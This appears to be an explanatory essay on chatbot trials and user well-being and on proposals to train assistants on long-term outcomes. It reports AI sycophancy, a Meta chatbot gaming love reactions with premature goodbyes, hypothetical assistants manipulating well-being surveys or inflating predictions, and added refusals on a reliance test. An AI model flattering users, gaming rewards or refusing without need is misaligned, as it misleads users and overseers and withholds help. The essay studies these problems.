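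Warm versions improved mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, though this advantage also shrank. After four weeks, there was no discernible difference in emotional or social health. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of ±0.05. Any effect was probably smaller than that of quitting Facebook, which improved people's feelings by 0.060 standard deviations.

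The trial also assigned topics at random. Half the participants talked about personal and emotional matters, and half debated British policy.

| Measure | Warm compared with cold versions | Emotional compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.4 | +0.6 (could be chance) |
| Likeable (0–100) | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
| Emotional health afterwards (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.06 |

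In both comparisons, ratings of how helpful the chatbot was gave a better idea of how people fared than ratings of how likeable it was. Two comparisons are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that it matters whether developers ask people about helpfulness or likeability.

The lower score for emotional topics doesn't show that those conversations did harm. Participants who had them ended the month about as well off as people in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot only once, while those who debated policy ended it better off. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

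### Acting on a chatbot's advice

Following advice takes more effort than rating it highly, so it's a stronger sign that people value it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) studied 2,302 British adults who each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. The chatbot also gave the control group advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed it.

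Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as depression, anxiety and mood, into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about that problem. At the follow-up the gap was 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. They were also no more likely than the control group to say the advice had made them feel better.

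People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11. But the difference was larger, 0.17, among those who had talked about hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely to take advice and to feel better. A company that surveyed only its satisfied users could therefore credit its chatbot with improvements that would have happened anyway.

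In this trial, discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o had no lasting advantage over chatting with it about hobbies. The results can't show whether talking to GPT-4o did people any good, because everyone in the trial talked to it.

Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Later well-being was 0.05 higher than with impersonal advice, though still no higher than in the hobby group. Here, people fared better with the advice they were more likely to follow. But when Kirk and colleagues let the chatbot remember earlier conversations, they found no effect on emotional or social health.

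*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind that compared two kinds of personalisation. For five days, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot that had either a memory of earlier sessions, a summary of their answers to a long survey, or no information about them. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days went by, and neither kind of personalisation increased that closeness. People also became less comfortable asking others for advice, except in the group whose chatbot had the survey answers. This could affect their well-being later, but comfort with asking for advice is not itself well-being, and the trial had no group without a chatbot.

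### Flattery

Preference feedback is most worrying when people like a response because it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people rated flattering responses 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and rated their own likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher.

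In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people who wrote to the other person in a conflict apologised or admitted fault 50% of the time after flattery and 75% of the time after criticism.

These results are about judgments and intentions, not well-being. Someone who refuses to apologise may hurt a friend more than themselves. Cheng and colleagues also did not test a neutral chatbot, so criticism may explain some of the difference.

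In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people and felt no better or worse. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which may have made those people seem slightly disappointing.

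In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

This is the most direct evidence that a system people prefer can leave them worse off, though only slightly and in one respect. The people who chose between the chatbots had only three exchanges with each, and a different group used one for three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues also picked topics on which flattery was likely to do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. A better test would let people choose again after several weeks of ordinary use.

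### Compared with no chatbot, or with a person

To find out whether AI assistants benefit people at all, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and blocked their access to AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The trial ran from May to July 2026. Like the Facebook experiments, it left out the people who value the service most, because participants had to be willing to stop using AI assistants for $40 a week.

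Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often. The study found no clear effect on their emotional state or broader well-being, and they spent about as much time working as before. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so they hadn't set out to replace their friends with it. But without it, some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead.

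The drop in loneliness is uncertain. It only just reached statistical significance, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the others, though Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this difference. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16. By then participants had access to ChatGPT again, and among those who shared their records, the two-week group's use was not clearly lower than the other group's. So most seem to have gone back to a service that may make them slightly lonelier. Either they hadn't noticed the effect, or they thought the help was worth it.

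UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-term students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot worked no better than the journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

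Studies that compare heavy and light users are harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 981 people access to ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it longest each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. But participants decided how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, but these users also chose how much to use it.

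### What the trials could have missed

None of these trials blocked or assigned a chatbot for more than four weeks, and the trial on following advice involved a single conversation. Someone who decides to retrain as a nurse after talking to GPT-4o won't know for years whether the advice was good. Harm may also be slow to appear. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that people who see less of others may become worse at connecting with them long before they feel lonely.

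Most of the participants were also paid to chat at set times, often about set topics. A person who turns to a chatbot after an argument may get more out of it than a volunteer completing a scheduled session. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which AI companions eased loneliness in the moment and were useful to isolated people. An average over the general population could hide such benefits.

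Several of the trials used old models, such as GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. Newer models may give better advice, though better performance on other tasks doesn't guarantee it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to judge replies to requests for help with self-discipline. The judges rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on most points, and both above the most popular replies on Reddit. The lead over Reddit grew when they considered the likely long-term benefit. These are outsiders' predictions, though, and Kumar and colleagues didn't follow up the people who had asked for help. The findings on warmth and flattery are less likely to go out of date, because they depend more on a chatbot's manner than on how much it knows.

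Broad questionnaires can also miss benefits that are small on average. If a warm chatbot improved the emotional health of one user in twenty by half a standard deviation and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by 0.025 standard deviations. That is well within the margin of error in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which allows for an effect of up to 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. If life satisfaction also changed by 0.05 standard deviations, and its standard deviation is 2 points, the change would be 0.1 points per person, worth £1,300 a year at HM Treasury's price for a WELLBY. A result of "no discernible effect" can therefore be consistent with benefits or harms that would matter a great deal across millions of users.

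### What a null result says about preferences

People may also want help that doesn't make them happier. A tenant who gets a deposit back with a chatbot's help has gained something, but a depression questionnaire probably won't detect it. So a trial that finds no change in well-being doesn't show that users were wrong to want the chatbot.

Users who expected a month with a warm chatbot to make them less lonely were probably mistaken, as Ed was about his house, but those who only wanted a pleasant ten minutes got that. The trials don't report how users expected the chatbot to affect their well-being, so we can't tell which users were which.

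The null results count against treating high ratings as evidence of higher well-being. The warm versions were clearly more engaging over the month, yet the people who used them were no better off emotionally at the end. A developer whose new model wins more comparisons can say that people like it more, but needs other evidence to say that it benefits them more.

The reply that people value things besides happiness is also more convincing when applied to practical help than to warmth. Users found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, so they mainly gained enjoyment, which faded.

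Kirk and colleagues found that wanting and liking moved in opposite directions for 23% of participants, who grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, a little like someone who craves Parfit's drug. Random variation in people's answers could account for many of these cases. It is less likely to explain why the pattern was more common with warm versions, which produced about one extra case for every 23 people. If such users keep coming back, that is poor evidence that the chatbot is good for them.

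## Training AI on measured well-being

To find out whether a chatbot helps people, developers could measure what happens to them later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that every provider of AI assistants offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and tested on long-term outcomes, such as less regret, steady progress toward goals and better relationships.

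The mode is meant for advice about life. Anderson and colleagues are content for developers to keep training on immediate preferences for coding or summarizing, where users can judge the result at once. In the new mode, users would also pick a role for the assistant. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges them. A coach that disagrees would briefly explain why, referring to the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch modes.

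The proposal's definition of well-being includes more accurate beliefs and better self-control as well as how people feel, so practical help, such as getting a tenant's deposit back, could also count. But a developer who measures several outcomes has to decide how much weight to give each one, as a government does when it builds an index from many aspects of well-being.

### Three signals, from cheap to expensive

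Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. An assistant trained on single replies learns to say that the other person is probably just busy. That reply may be fine on any given day, but after weeks of hearing it the user may still not have faced the situation honestly.

The cheapest alternative is to score each reply for behaviors that psychologists link to well-being. A reply would score well for helping the user live with uncertainty instead of settling the question too soon, inviting them to consider the other person's point of view, or comforting them without endorsing their version of events. A developer could score millions of replies this way. But people who readily see other points of view may be happier for other reasons, so a chatbot that encourages this might not make anyone happier. Anderson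 and colleagues accept that researchers would have to check such scores against real outcomes.

A more expensive option is to train a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how the conversation will turn out for the user. The developer would need to follow up with some users to train this model, but could then apply it to many other conversations.

The slowest training signal comes from comparing whole conversations by their effects on users. Training would favor conversations that left users with less regret or more clarity over those that left them wishing they had seen the problem sooner. The developer might have to wait weeks for the result of each comparison.

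This last signal is still a kind of preference feedback. Someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice is judging a choice, as Ed does when he says he wouldn't buy his house again. They judge it after living with the consequences, which makes their judgment better evidence than a rating given within seconds, though people may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

### Spreading a late reward over a conversation

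Suppose a survey four weeks later shows that a conversation of thirty replies went well for the user. The developer has one result and doesn't know which replies deserve the credit. The model that predicts outcomes can help through *potential-based shaping*, which gives the assistant a bonus after each reply:

bonus = γ × (predicted outcome after the reply) − (predicted outcome before it)

Here γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. If γ is 1, the two count equally. In an invented example, the predicted outcome is 0.40 at the start and rises to 0.55 after the first reply, so the reply earns a reward of 0.15. The table continues the example to the end of the conversation.

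| Step | Prediction before | Prediction after | Bonus | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 | |
| Second reply | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.05 | |
| Follow-up survey | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.70 |

The prediction drops to zero at the end because there is nothing left to predict. The assistant's total is 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.50 + 0.70 = 0.30. This equals the real outcome (0.70) minus the starting prediction (0.40), because the predictions in between cancel out. The assistant can't affect the starting prediction, so the behavior that leads to the best real outcomes also earns the highest total. The bonuses only help it learn sooner which replies were useful.

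In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that bonuses of this form never change which behavior is best. They also proved that any other kind of bonus may change it, unless the developer knows more about the situation. In one early experiment, researchers rewarded a program learning to ride a bicycle for making progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in loops, collecting the reward again and again. Similarly, an assistant that received a bonus whenever a user's mood rose, and no penalty when it fell, could learn to upset people and then cheer them up. With potential-based shaping and γ at 1, the penalty for upsetting them would cancel the bonus for cheering them up again.

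Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learning methods, these bonuses have the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of what each situation is worth. Accurate predictions therefore speed up learning, but inaccurate ones can do harm in practice because developers stop training long before an assistant has found the best possible behavior.

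Shaping can't correct a wrong goal. If flattery raises people's survey scores without improving their lives, then flattery is the best behavior by that measure, and shaping helps the assistant learn it faster. Anderson and colleagues likewise write that shaping helps with assigning credit but not with specifying the goal.

The method also depends on measuring the real outcome. Suppose flattery raises the prediction from 0.40 to 0.60, but the user ends up at 0.30. If the user answers the survey, the assistant's total is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, so it gains nothing from the flattery. If the user doesn't answer and the developer uses the last prediction instead, the total is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. An assistant could then increase its total by inflating the prediction whenever users ignore the survey.

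### How many users it takes

The trials of chatbots suggest that effects on well-being are small, so a developer might want to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions of an assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the developer needs this many users in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For comparison, the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots had 2,028 participants in total. If only 60% of users answered the follow-up survey, the developer would have to enrol about 10,500 in each group. Also asking everyone about their well-being at the start would reduce the number of answers needed. If people's first and second answers correlated at 0.7, the developer would need 51% as many (1 − 0.7²), or about 3,200 per group.

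A company with millions of users can manage that, so it could check whether a new version leaves people better or worse off than the old one. Training is much harder, because the developer has to learn which replies to encourage. Suppose a month of use had an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and 300 replies contributed equally to it. Detecting the effect of one reply in the same way would take 300² times as many users, or more than 560 million per group. Developers would instead have to use the more easily collected signals to look for patterns across many replies.

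*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) raises another difficulty. Users' lives change for many reasons unrelated to AI. A large randomized trial can account for this, but one user's low score may just reflect a bereavement, and a training method that attributed the score to the last conversation would wrongly penalize the AI.

### What developers have trained on so far

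*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using "love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can add to its replies. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers trained a second model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, then used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

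| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the version with the highest weight on love reactions learned to attract hearts by saying goodbye too soon, sometimes several times in a row, with phrases like "bye, sending love!" Both versions trained on love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

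Han and colleagues chose love reactions partly because users who gave them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Continued use is evidence that those users liked the chatbot, but little evidence that they benefited from it. The prediction model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where what people like may well differ from what helps them.

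*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be more engaging. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences between replies. Meta also chose some training examples by predicting whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Seven of eight new versions increased engagement in tests lasting seven days each. A week may be too short even to show that people will keep liking a chatbot, since the appeal of warm chatbots faded over a month in the British trial.

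Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts that people see, have a longer history with this problem. Denton and colleagues write that early systems were optimized for clicks, views and likes, until platforms noticed that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests. Most platforms then turned to measures such as whether people kept coming back. Some have tried to develop well-being measures from users' direct feedback. For example, a platform can ask a small share of viewers whether a video was worth their time, train a model to predict their answers, and use the predictions to rank videos for everyone. This is closer to what Anderson and colleagues want, but viewers may say a video was worth their time even if they lost sleep watching it. Denton and colleagues consider optimizing recommendations for long-term well-being an unsolved problem.

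OpenAI has tried training on good conduct. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with AI-written conversations designed to bring out fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and care about risks. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good reply. In one conversation, a user writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier. The criteria reward the assistant for clearly withdrawing the claim and not inventing another source.

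On 53 other tests, the trained model did better than a comparison model by an average of 9.1 percentage points. It did better on 44 of them and significantly worse on only three. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked, so the gains came from the criteria, not the conversations.

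This is similar to the cheapest of the three signals, and it shows that developers can use such criteria to change a model's behavior well beyond the training examples. But the tests also grade what the model writes. On a test of unhealthy emotional reliance, for example, the model's score rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000, while refusals on that test rose by 33 percentage points. Refusing may be right if a user is starting to treat the chatbot as their only friend, or it may leave a lonely person with nobody to talk to, and finding out which would require following up with the users.

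Denton and colleagues (November 2026) name no deployed assistant trained on users' measured well-being. They say long-term evidence about users usually arrives after a model has been developed and rarely influences its training. Meta's and OpenAI's systems fit that description.

### Agreeing on what a good assistant does

Developers could also stop looking for a single score to maximize. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. One reason it gives is that people work out their preferences from deeper values, which they can't always trade off against each other. Training on a well-being score instead of a preference score wouldn't meet this objection, because it would still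 reduce those values to one number.

Anthropic takes a similar approach with the constitution it uses to train its Claude models. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the version published in January 2026 moves away from training Claude to follow a simple list. Under the constitution, Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. The constitution allows for reliance on Claude that users would endorse on reflection. Setting this standard for Claude's behavior is different from training it on how users' lives turn out.

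In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want to combine standards with measurement. The team includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They define positive alignment as building AI systems that stay safe and also actively support human flourishing, with users and communities deciding what flourishing involves. They propose training on records of long relationships with users, so that an assistant learns when to resist a passing wish that conflicts with a goal the user has stated.

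Since such records are hard to collect, Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest short-term signs that might predict flourishing. One is whether people feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others. Another is whether an assistant that helps someone with a task also builds the skills they need to do it alone. The second is especially promising because researchers can check it without asking how anyone feels, for example by giving the person a similar task a month later without the assistant.

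Developers can use outcomes to test the standards they set for an assistant. A developer could write down that a good assistant challenges users who seem to be deceiving themselves, then run a trial with follow-up surveys to see whether people who get such challenges end up better off. If they don't, the developer should reconsider the standard. Using surveys to test a few rules is much easier than using them to grade every reply.

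### Could an assistant game the survey?

The most serious objection to training on measured well-being is that an assistant might learn to raise people's scores without improving their lives. It could lower their regret by telling them they had decided well. It could raise their life satisfaction by persuading them to expect less, or get them into the habit of giving higher numbers. Nobody would have to intend this, because training reinforces whatever tends to come before a high score. An assistant that talks to someone every day for a month has many chances to influence how they see their life.

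Meta's researchers could catch their chatbot's trick by counting how often it said "bye". It would be harder to notice an assistant that made people slightly more content with bad jobs, because its replies might seem merely kind even to someone who read the conversations carefully.

Developers can send surveys at random times and through a separate channel, so that the assistant can't prepare people for them. They can ask calibration questions, which should reveal some changes in how people use the scale. They can also check facts, such as whether the tenant got the deposit back, or ask friends how the user is doing, as Levitt did in his coin-toss study. The most useful check is to keep some of these measures out of training. If users report higher life satisfaction after training but their friends notice no change and the facts are the same, the developer should suspect that the assistant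 has learned to influence the answers.

A developer can also use the measure as a limit instead of a reward. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes using long-term data about users in either way. With a limit, the developer might refuse to release any version that left users clearly worse off than the previous one. Training would not reward the assistant for raising the score, so it would have much less reason to manipulate anyone. Anderson and colleagues also suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them, which seems the right order.

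### Privacy and missing answers

Long-term follow-ups require a company to collect sensitive facts about people's moods, relationships and regrets, possibly alongside their private conversations. Anderson and colleagues reply that the surveys should be voluntary and ask for as little as possible. They add that companies already train on engagement, which can also affect people's lives, and that nobody audits this. That criticism of current practice is fair, but a record of someone's depression is still sensitive. Privacy is another reason to start with evaluation, because a trial needs answers from thousands of users, while a training signal might need them from far more.

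Missing answers can mislead a developer even if nobody games the survey. Suppose 1,000 people use each of two versions of an assistant. With version A, 800 people would rate their lives at 7.5 and 200 at 5, for an average of 7.0. With version B, everyone would rate their lives at 7.1, so B is slightly better on average. But if half of A's unhappy users ignore the survey, A's average would appear to be (800 × 7.5 + 100 × 5) / 900, or about 7.2. The developer would pick the wrong version, and training on such data would reward an assistant for driving unhappy users away.

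Developers should therefore try to follow up with everyone who started, including people who quit, and compare response rates between versions. They can also recalculate the result with low scores for everyone who didn't answer. If that changes which version scores higher, the survey doesn't establish which is better. These checks only work if developers have permission to contact people outside the app, because otherwise people could drop out of the study just by closing it.

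### Whose idea of a good life?

Training on well-being also requires a developer to decide what counts as doing well. An assistant trained on daily mood might encourage an unemployed user to enjoy their free time, while one trained on life satisfaction might push them to apply for jobs. Anderson and colleagues would deal with this by letting users choose the assistant's role, see the reasons for any pushback and overrule it. They admit that defaults, labels and the design of the app can still steer users, and want outsiders to be able to check what the assistant aims for in each role.

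Letting users set their own goals goes further, and it fits the proposal by Laukkonen and colleagues. One person might ask for help sleeping more and another for help finishing a novel. The developer would find it harder to say whether one version of the assistant was better overall, because progress on a novel and an extra hour of sleep have no common unit.

A user's own goals also leave out effects on other people. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to drop a demanding friend may feel relieved and report no regret, while the friend is miserable. Anderson and colleagues therefore want limits on harm to other people, though a developer would rarely have data on the friend.

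Some critics think developers could get the same benefits without new training, by adding a coach setting to an existing model. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep reverting to pleasing people. Developers could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to either a specially trained coach or an ordinary model instructed to act like one. If both groups were doing equally well months later, the extra training would be hard to justify.

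An optional coaching mode can help only the people who turn it on, and those who prefer a flattering chatbot may never do so. A company could reach them by making the mode the default, but then it could no longer say that users had asked to be challenged.
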